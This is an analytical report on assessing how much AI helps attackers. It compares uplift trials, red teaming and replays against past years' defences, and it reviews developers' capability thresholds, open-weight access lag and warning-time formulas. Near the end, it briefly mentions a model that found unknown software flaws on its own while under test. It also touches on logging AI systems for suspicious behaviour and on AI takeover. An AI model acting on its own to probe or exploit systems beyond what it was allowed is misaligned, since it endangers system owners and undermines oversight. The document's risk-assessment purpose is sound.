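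Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual increase. If each new model raises attackers' success by 30% over the previous one, every release looks like a modest step, but after five releases success has risen by a factor of 1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7. Anthropic avoids this in its Mythos Preview assessment by measuring uplift against the tools of 2023. With a fixed baseline, however, withholding one release would prevent only part of the measured uplift, because attackers would still have last year's model.

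Estimating harm requires several numbers besides uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts from the risk with little or no use of AI, then adjusts the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success, and the damage when they succeed. If AI brings in 50% more attackers, doubles how often each one attacks, and raises the chance of success by 50%, expected harm is 1.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5 times as high. An uplift trial would normally measure only the change in the chance of success, because researchers fix the number of participants and tell them what to attempt.

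### Comparing the methods

The main difference is that the assessor varies the attacker's tools in an uplift trial and the year of the defences in a retrospective comparison.

| | Uplift trial | Expert red teaming | Retrospective comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Task, time and type of person | Model and broad scenario | AI system, task and budget |
| Defences | Usually absent | Only in the experts' judgement | The central variable, though often without people who respond |
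| Sample | About 10 to 160 people | A few to a few dozen experts | Ideally dozens of systems for each year |
| Main cost | Participants' time | Specialists' time | Rebuilding old systems |
| Out of date when | Models or users improve | Models improve | Models improve, but the old defences are reusable |
| Future models | A trend, if researchers repeat the same trial | Informed opinion | A date, if premises about AI and defences hold |

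Gupta and colleagues are a partial exception on defences, because their graders estimated the chance that security forces would stop each plot, but these estimates were expert judgements rather than tests. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the study did not test whether suppliers would refuse their orders.

The costs of uplift trials and replays may be closer than they seem. Active Site's participants attended 37 sessions on average, or roughly 22,600 hours in total. Assuming a wage of $20 an hour, their time would cost about $450,000, excluding staff and laboratory costs. The computing for the replay test of three AI systems described earlier would cost about $370,000, excluding the most laborious part of the test. But testing a new model by replay requires only more computing, while a trial requires more people. Sperisen and colleagues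 could rerun RAND's challenges for the price of a meal because the target machines still existed.

Repeating human trials can cost less than this. The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests estimating once how long a set of software tasks would take someone with 2022 tools, then timing people on those tasks with each new model. The post puts the cost at about $10,000 per model for 50 tasks. This would give a trend against a fixed baseline, although the baseline would be estimated rather than measured with a control group.

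A single trial or red-teaming exercise provides almost no evidence about future models, but three repeated trials on an unchanged task would be a better basis for a forecast than two doubtfully matched years.

### Where the methods disagree

Even a large uplift can add little harm if defences are strong. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of fraudulent emails, which filters can catch whether a person or a machine wrote them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the share of emails that would fool their reader from 1% to 4%, and that filters stop 99% of them. Out of a million emails, the number that succeed rises from 100 to 400, compared with a rise from 10,000 to 40,000 without filters.

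A trial would measure the same fourfold uplift in both cases, even though the extra harm differs by a factor of a hundred. A retrospective comparison would show the difference, because the system would succeed against inboxes from before good filters existed but fail against today's. A trial without filters would also miss any improvement AI made in getting emails past them.

The opposite error, missing a real danger, is more worrying. RAND's trial found little average uplift, which might have reassured the owner of an old server. Yet Sperisen and colleagues now think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. Suppose that AI raises the share of novices who can break into an old server from 1% to 3%. In a trial with 75 people in each group, about one person would succeed without AI and two with it, which is not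 a statistically significant difference. Among 100,000 people willing to try, 2,000 more would be able to break in, and each could choose the weakest server they found. An assessor who knew how many servers of that age were still running would see the danger much sooner than one who had only the trial results.

Combining retrospective counterfactuals with uplift studies and red teaming would correct some of their errors. For example, researchers could randomly assign people to work with or without AI and have them attack preserved systems from several different years.

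| | 2005 defences | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 80% | 55% | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| With AI | 95% | 85% | 60% | 25% | 6% |
| Risk ratio | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Difference in points | 15 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 4 |

If overwhelming a year's defences means succeeding at least half the time, people with AI can overwhelm defences as recent as those of 2015, and people without it can overwhelm those of 2010. Since a competent person could already defeat the 2010 defences without AI, AI has added about five years. The control group, who work without AI, prevents the mistake of crediting AI with the whole gap between eras.

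The same AI system also produces risk ratios from 1.2 to 3.0, depending on the age of the target. The ratio is highest against the newest defences, where hardly anyone succeeds, but the most extra successes come from systems 11 to 16 years old. Most trials use a single target, so their results cover only one column of this table, and researchers don't state which one. They could at least report the age of the defences on the systems they use.

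The combined test would need many participants, and it would still have the weakness that RAND's trial exposed, because an agent may do far better alone than with a novice in charge. Adding a group of agents working without human help would be sensible. Anthropic did this in its virology trial, where five unaided runs of Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures and the people using it averaged 4.3. Red teamers could then look for attacks that the fixed tasks do not include. Because they could try to break into the test systems, their ratings of the model's help should depend less on what each expert imagines the defences to be.

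## Comparison with the capability thresholds of AI developers

Many AI developers publish safety policies that set out in advance how they will respond to test results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies before the 2026 revisions, and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements.

### How developers write a threshold

A developer works back from a threat model to the ability that attackers lack, as Halstead and Righetti did with elite exploits. It then looks for tests that would show that a model supplies that ability, and lists the safeguards it would need once one does.

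In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, a model crosses one threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards include filters on dangerous requests, vetting of users whom Anthropic exempts from the filters, a continual search for ways to bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model.

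The test is the least definite part of these thresholds. Anthropic sometimes names a score in advance, such as the 1.8 critical failures in its virology trial. But since October 2024 its policy has not tied thresholds to particular tests, because tests chosen long beforehand could miss a new danger or indicate one too early. Staff instead use all the evidence to argue whether a model has reached a threshold.

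The 2026 policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Its commitments at the highest thresholds are therefore weaker than the measures it thinks would keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

### The frameworks in force

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July, as current. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and no newer version appears to have replaced it. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties in California and the European Union and partly overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

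The table paraphrases the main thresholds. The Google DeepMind entries follow the company's September 2025 wording. Its April update merged the section on AI research with the one on misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | None | High: removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
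| Biological and chemical | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds; separately, replaces the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new one | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff at no more than five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equals a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: automates AI research fully | Automates a research team's work at similar cost, or substantially speeds up AI progress |

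OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires High systems to have adequate safeguards before release and Critical systems to have them during development as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from 5 March, describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability. Five months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in its forthcoming model Astra. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release as a result. OpenAI therefore acted because it could not show that Astra lacked the ability, without first having to prove that Astra had it.

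Anthropic has no cyber threshold, although it restricted Claude Mythos Preview largely because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog analysis of the company's second risk assessment, focuses on the implications for cybersecurity, which run through much of the 186-page document. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks it odd to leave them out. Anthropic has itself proposed legislation that would require developers to test for four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations. The restriction on Mythos Preview suggests that a developer can respond sensibly to a danger for which it has no threshold. However, outsiders could not have known in advance what would prompt the restriction, and Anthropic could have decided against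 it without breaking its own rules.

### Baselines fixed to a past year

A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021". That baseline appears to still apply. For AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers' output with what they could do in 2024. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is what a well-funded team could have managed with only the best AI models of 2023.

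Using a fixed year as the baseline keeps small increases from adding up to a large one unnoticed, but the result depends on the year chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 2% with the best models of 2023, 4% with last year's model and 5% with the newest. A developer could truthfully report that the newest model raises the chance by a quarter compared with last year's model, by a factor of 2.5 compared with 2023, or by a factor of 5 compared with 2021.

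ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and GPT-4 in early 2023, so a comparison with a 2021 baseline captures nearly everything chatbots have added, while a 2023 baseline already includes the first few years of those additions. The 2021 baseline is also harder to recreate, because volunteers in 2026 have used chatbots for years.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline and a retrospective counterfactual both compare a present system with a past year, but the baseline uses the attacker's tools from that year, while the counterfactual uses the defences. The next table uses invented success rates for a small criminal group attacking a company.

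| | Defences of 2021 | Defences of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 4% |
| Tools of 2026 | 40% | 12% |

An assessor with a 2021 tool baseline reads down the right-hand column and finds that AI has tripled the group's chances, from 4% to 12%. An assessor using a retrospective counterfactual looks at the 40% in the bottom left. Neither has measured the overall rise in risk since 2021, from 10% to 12%. In this example, better defences have offset most of the risk AI added, but companies still using 2021 defences face four times their old risk.

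Whether this case should trigger a threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If the purpose is to limit the harm that AI causes, the tripling matters, because the risk would have fallen to 4% without AI. But a rise from 10% to 12% may not require much response if the purpose is to keep total risk below some ceiling. Anthropic's policy allows for both views, because it requires the company to acknowledge significant absolute risk in its risk reports even when other companies' models would pose most of that risk anyway.

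The right-hand column changes every year, so a threshold written for the defences of 2025 will gradually stop matching the danger it was meant to represent. Google DeepMind accepts that developers will have to revise their levels as society adapts. This is reasonable, but it gives a company an excuse to raise a threshold just as its models approach it. A developer who argues that society has adapted should have to show how many organisations have adopted the new defences, because a defence protects people only when it is used. Revisions should also be able to lower a threshold. For example, the population's lost immunity to smallpox is a reason to lower a biological threshold.

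### Counting AI progress in years

Anthropic's threshold for AI research also measures progress in years. Its models cross the threshold if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise have taken two. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve by a factor of 3 in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. At double the pace, the combined factor for one year would be 9 × 9 = 81.

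Unlike an era gap, this threshold does not account for defenders. If AI progress and defensive progress both doubled, Anthropic would still have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has revised the definition three times in 2026. Version 3.0, from February, referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic changed this wording in April, after readers asked whether it meant doubling AI progress or researchers' productivity. The company meant the former. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools merely kept progress from slowing down, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

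Doubling the rate of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that new algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast, because some progress comes from more computing power. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, since the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. A reader who took version 3.0 to mean a doubling of productivity would have expected Anthropic to act at a labour speed-up of 2 times.

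The current definition has no fixed calendar years. Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Anthropic must therefore judge when the help became significant. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pace was 1 until 2024, 1.2 in 2025 and is 2.3 now. If AI caused the faster pace of 2025, the right baseline is 1 and the pace has more than doubled. If hiring and bigger computers caused it, the baseline is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.9, just short of the threshold.

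### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the AI-research threshold. The announcement was in a document it filed with the US regulator while preparing to sell shares to the public, a process that required it to describe risks to the business. Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

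*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's wording changed. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. The 9 November assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, concluded that the model itself had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic declared the threshold met. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

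Acting on expectation has a clear advantage if safeguards have to be in place before the acceleration. Benchmarks measure finished models, so a faster trend shows up only after the research behind it is over. Safeguards introduced in response to that trend will be too late.

Observed progress already appeared close to the threshold. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration from AI below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, in which the company found it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's later estimate was also about 2, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its range as roughly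 1.3 to 3. Taken at face value, such an estimate gives roughly even odds that the true figure is above the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls this an "early warning threshold". METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold well before it becomes very dangerous, and a good threshold should arguably allow this.

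### What a projection should have to show

Outsiders cannot check the forecasts behind the November determination. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date. Anthropic's redactions from METR's October assessment included forecasts for future models. METR saw much of the redacted evidence and reports that a good deal of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it would probably not have settled the matter.

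How much evidence a projection needs depends on what follows from it. Let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the loss from lacking safeguards that were needed. If p is the probability that the threshold will be crossed, acting early is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + L).

If the loss would be 20 times the cost of the measure that prevents it, the probability has to exceed 1/21, or about 5%. If the loss would be twice the cost, the probability has to exceed 1/3.

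Anthropic's plans at this threshold include logging all its critical AI development, searching the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and pursuing ambitious security research. These measures are expensive but not ruinous, and they would be useful even if the acceleration came late, so a rather uncertain forecast can justify them, though it could not justify telling every hospital to replace its equipment.

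Under the same formula, a developer needs much stronger evidence to conclude that it does not have to act. If a 5% probability is enough to justify safeguards, the developer has to show that the probability is below 5%. Stating "less than a factor of 2" falls well short of that if the developer privately considers a higher figure plausible.

Even a forecast that only has to justify measures that impose little burden should give a quantity, a date and a probability, because nobody can score it otherwise. It should also rest on more than two observations. Anthropic requires three generations of models to establish its baseline pace, which matches AI Impacts' practice of waiting for a third data point. However, Anthropic's policy sets no such minimum for the expected pace. If a company has to keep its forecasts secret, it could deposit them with an outside reviewer, who would publish the scores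 a year later. The scores would show how far to trust the company's next forecast without revealing current research.

A projected matched year would have to meet the same requirements, and it would currently fail all of them because nobody has measured even two matched years. Its inputs would be easier to publish, though, because the old defences are not a trade secret and a developer could release success rates against them without explaining how it trained the model.

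### Vague levels and changing definitions

Much of the criticism of existing thresholds concerns their wording. Reasonable people can disagree about what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help, or as a "substantial" acceleration. The thresholds contain few numbers, and those they do contain, such as the doubling of AI progress, have proved hard to measure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's document also does not discuss the details of its tests.

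This leaves much to the developer's judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI-research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that the decision was more subjective than it would have liked. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report from that month did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Axios reported that by August Anthropic was even less confident, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

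Outside assessments of the frameworks raise a similar concern about who decides. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the regular risk reports but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the April update an improvement overall but criticises its thin governance section and its dependence on internal judgement. GovAI also argues that honest limits are better than promises a company would not keep. This is a fair argument for Anthropic's rewrite, but it is equally a reason for regulators to set some of the thresholds.

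More precise thresholds would not necessarily be better. Anthropic's early policy required a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a factor of 6 in scale short of the threshold. This buffer was a numerical margin, like a minimum era gap. Anthropic found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and it dropped the requirement in October 2024 because the science could not support confident predictions of that kind. A minimum gap of, say, ten years would probably raise the same difficulty, because an assessor might have no reliable way to tell whether a model was nine years from the present or twelve.

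### The matched year as a trigger

The sixth premise of the retrospective argument puts the danger threshold at the date when the matched year reaches the present. Making this a formal trigger would have advantages. Current thresholds mostly omit defences or reduce them to a word like "hardened", whereas a matched year includes them and stays current as they improve. The comparison would also not saturate as Anthropic's tests did, because experimenters can add each new year's defences. A system that beat every year's defences, including the latest, would have reached the threshold.

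A replay test also has known error rates, unlike a threshold worded as "significantly help". Suppose the trigger is at least 20 successes against 40 servers. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% would miss the trigger about 44% of the time. Lowering the trigger to 16 reduces this to 8%, but a model with a true rate of only 30% would then reach it about one time in nine. A regulator could openly decide how to balance missing capable models against flagging weaker ones.

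The objections are stronger. The trigger depends on the level of harm, the budget, the defenders' response and the kind of attack, and a developer free to choose all of these could move the matched year by a decade without changing its model. The method also applies to only part of what the frameworks cover. It works fairly well for attacks on software but much less well for biology, because researchers cannot recreate a past population's immunity or hospitals in a laboratory. It hardly makes sense for AI research, where there is no defender to overwhelm.

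The crossing date is also a poor time to act, because organisations with older defences would already be exposed and developers would have no time to prepare safeguards. An earlier trigger avoids this, but whoever sets it has to justify how many years earlier it should be.

For these reasons the matched year seems better suited to an early warning than to a final threshold. Developers' frameworks already have room for such warnings. Anthropic's policy states that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences, and in April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in some domains, apparently to follow abilities below its critical levels. A warning might apply when a model takes control of at least 16 of 40 servers, drawn at random from those in use five years earlier, against simulated administrators who respond as real ones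 did. The developer would then have to pay for an independent test against current defences before releasing the model more widely, and tell the owners of older systems what it had found. A false alarm would mean paying for a test and perhaps delaying the wider release by a few weeks, so a fairly uncertain matched year could be good enough for this purpose.

Matched years can also help to explain risk to people who do not follow AI. The head of a hospital can check their servers against the statement "This model can break into most company servers that have not been updated since 2018", but not against "High capability in Cybersecurity". The statement has to be based on a test. Without one, the year is only a guess, and readers could easily mistake it for a measurement because it is specific.

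## How slow adoption should enter a risk estimate

Warning owners of old servers that a model can break into their machines is useful only if they have time to replace them. If replacement takes three years and attackers will have the model in one, the last owners to act will be exposed for two years. A risk estimate therefore has to account for how attackers' access and defenders' progress change over time.

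Let N(t) be the number of attacks that people attempt in month t, E(t) the exposed share of targets in that month, and L(t) the average loss when an attack succeeds. Then

expected harm = sum over all months t of N(t) × E(t) × L(t).

The formula assumes that attackers choose targets at random, so that the exposed share is also the chance that an attempt succeeds.

The timing of attacks matters as well as their number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 100 attempts in the first half of a year and 900 in the second, while patching cuts the exposed share from 80% in the first half to 20% in the second. They succeed 100 × 0.8 + 900 × 0.2 = 260 times. If they make the 900 attempts in the first half and the 100 in the second, they succeed 900 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2 = 740 times. An assessor who multiplied the year's 1,000 attempts by the average exposed share of 50% would get 500 in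 both cases.

Crime reports and surveys of attackers' intentions help estimate the number of attempts, which also depends on how many people can get a capable model. To estimate the exposed share, analysts can combine a matched year with data on which defences organisations have adopted. Insurance records and downward counterfactuals inform the loss estimate. Uplift trials measure only the attackers' chance of success. They should be considered with the exposed share because a novice with a model can overwhelm more targets than a novice without one.

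Defenders can reduce any of the three terms. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing expected harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or how widely they have spread. They divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy, which correspond closely to attempts, exposed share and loss. Against attacks on critical infrastructure, for example, international agreements to prosecute attackers would discourage attempts, better information sharing would help stop attacks, and backup power for hospitals would limit the damage.

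### The adaptation window

The access lag is the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that society should use this time to prepare. She accepts that AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but doubts that governments could indefinitely keep the necessary models from spreading.

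Toner's reason is that a policy aimed at the frontier covers only the most advanced systems of the day, which need enormous computing clusters. A policy aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, has to cover every system with that ability, and the cost of building one falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

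Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets everyone reach a higher level for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a dangerous ability first and can stay ahead as others acquire it. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. At that pace, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be four years behind.

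That calculation assumes, for simplicity, that each group can use only the models it trains itself. If a developer publishes its model's weights, a small group can download them instead of waiting four years. The access lag for most attackers is therefore roughly the lag of the best open-weight models, plus the time these take to become cheap to run.

Toner calls the gap an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly see that a dangerous ability is coming, which may be before any model has it, and ends when attackers can get it. Better forecasting makes the buffer start earlier, and a modest delay in release makes it end later. She warns that it may still be too short, particularly if AI advances very fast or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no access lag.

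### How long the access lag is

For cyberattacks, recent estimates put open-weight models about half a year behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June, did about as well on short tasks as the closed Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the simulated 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag in October for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

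Estimates of the lag in general ability are a little shorter. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap since January on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December.

The measured lag between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. One plausible reason is that developers can train on public tests, in which case the shorter figures understate the lag. The lag can also lengthen after a sudden advance. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not show whether open models would soon match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. Later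 in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that this new Chinese model was still well below the latest closed models.

Access continues to widen after a model's weights are public. An August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found, across more than 5,000 open models, that the size needed for one particular benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Running costs are falling too. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. The number of attempts is therefore likely to grow in stages, starting with groups that can rent servers.

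These lags start when a closed model is released. Its developer may have had the model for months before then, but defenders can use that time only if someone tells them about the model. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, therefore measure society's time to respond from when the developer informs the government. If an ability takes nine months to spread and the developer tells no one for the first three, defenders have six months to respond.

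### The timing rule

Defenders have enough time if

warning time + access lag ≥ defence lead time,

where the warning time is how long before a leading model reaches the dangerous level the alarm sounds. Writing W, A and D for the three, the warning time must be at least D − A.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that protecting the chosen share of targets takes 36 months and the access lag is 9. The alarm must sound at least 36 − 9 = 27 months before a leading model reaches the dangerous level. If the relevant ability doubles every 6 months, 27 months is 4.5 doublings, and the trigger belongs at 1/2^4.5, or about 1/23, of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 3 months, there are 9 doublings and the trigger belongs at 1/512. In general, for a doubling time T, the trigger is at

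2^(−(D − A)/T)

of the dangerous level. Because the doubling time is in the exponent, halving it squares the fraction.

The lead time has to include everything from the alarm until the last target is protected. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the results. Organisations can usually estimate how long installation will take, but may forget to count the time it takes to agree on what to install. If reaching agreement adds 6 months in the example, the warning time rises to 33 months and the trigger falls to about 1/45.

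An assessor who sets the trigger at 1/23 and then finds that the ability is doubling every 3 months will have started the defences too late. A leading model will reach the dangerous level after 13.5 months and attackers will have the ability after 22.5 months, but the defences take 36 months. How much this matters depends on how many targets are still exposed when attackers get the ability.

Suppose that defenders protect 2.5% of all targets each month until they reach 90%. Once the ability is widely available, attackers make 200 attempts a month, and each successful attempt costs $500,000. The table shows the expected harm over the first 36 months of wide availability.

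| When the alarm sounds | Preparation before wide availability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 27 months before a leading model reaches the dangerous level | 36 months | $0.36 billion |
| 13.5 months before | 22.5 months | $0.59 billion |
| When it reaches the level | 9 months | $1.27 billion |
| When the ability is widely available | None | $1.98 billion |

A late alarm can still prevent substantial harm. The first 9 months of preparation prevent about $0.7 billion of harm, while the last 13.5 months prevent only about $0.2 billion, because most targets already have protection by then. The timing rule gives the start date needed to reach a chosen level of protection, but it does not show that every month of warning is worth its cost.

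### When "a twenty-third of the dangerous level" means something

A fraction like 1/23 makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, where twice the score means twice the ability. That ability must also grow at a fairly steady rate, and the danger must depend on it.

The length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in an expert's working time, comes closest. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks. Task length grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to roughly three hours for the best models of early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, but every 5.7 months from 2024 onward.

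Suppose the dangerous level were 170 hours, about a month of an expert's work. A trigger at 1/23 of that would be about 7.5 hours. GPT-5.3 Codex, a model in the study, managed 3.1 hours when it could process two million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) and 10.5 hours with ten million. It would have been below the trigger on the smaller budget and above it on the larger. The two results differ by about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate, which is more than most estimates of the access lag. The policy would therefore have to state the token budget along with the trigger.

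At 1/512, the trigger would be 20 minutes, which leading models passed long ago. When progress is that fast and defences are that slow, the rule implies that the work should already have begun and can start without further tests of the models.

Percentage scores are unsuitable for setting a trigger at a fraction of the dangerous level. A twenty-third of a perfect score is about 4%, but a model may take years to reach 4% on a hard test and then only months to get most of the rest. On an index where equal differences represent equal progress, an assessor can set the trigger a fixed number of points below the dangerous level. In Edwards and Emberson's data, the leading OpenAI model rose from about 126 points in March 2023 to 158 in April 2026, or roughly 0.9 points a month. At that rate, 27 months of warning would require a trigger about 23 points below the dangerous level. The recent gap of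 8 points for a lag of four months implies a rate of 2 points a month, which would put the trigger 54 points below. The choice of trend therefore matters as much here as it does for matched years.

No scale helps much if the ability appears in one jump. In the Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview improved so much on its predecessor that a trigger set at an intermediate number of exploits would have given no warning.

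### Where the rule fails

The access lag is zero if the developer's own systems cause the harm. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident, the model found previously unknown flaws by itself while still under test, so there was no wait for it to spread. With A = 0, the warning in the example must cover all 36 months, or six doublings at the slower pace, and the trigger falls to 1/64.

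A rule that applies at the moment of release would miss this danger, as Lawfare points out, because the model has not been released. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the British and American government institutes assessed models only before external release and could not track models used inside companies. Clymer and colleagues thought most safety practices would take over two years to prepare. Containment by the developer may take less time, since one company can isolate its computers faster than every hospital can replace its equipment, so it is probably the better defence to plan around in such cases. Toner does not extend her argument to AI takeover, because people have adapted to criminals using new tools before but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

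The rule also doesn't work if defences can never reach the chosen share. If adoption will stall at 90%, no trigger is early enough to protect 95%. The remaining 10% can matter more than its size suggests, because attackers can try more than one target. An attacker who can try 20 targets at random has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of finding at least one that is exposed, so protecting 90% of targets would reduce this attacker's chance of success only from 100% to 88%. Owners of systems that will never get the new defence could disconnect them from the network or arrange for someone else to provide the service during an outage.

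Protecting most targets also helps little if a single success would be catastrophic. Suppose attackers make 50 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. To reduce that to 1%, defenders would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.02%, which few defences achieve. The formula for expected harm still holds, but with a loss this large the result depends almost entirely on tiny success rates that nobody can measure. Preventing attempts and delaying access then become more valuable. For an engineered disease, the measures Toner suggests, such as better monitoring, stockpiled protective equipment and the ability to scale up vaccine production quickly, would also help contain a first success before it became a catastrophe.

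### Counting the same delay twice

Some tests already include the slow spread of defences. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Every user of those releases was exposed until the fixes were delivered, however promptly they installed updates. An assessor who reduced the result by the share of users who update promptly would therefore understate the danger.

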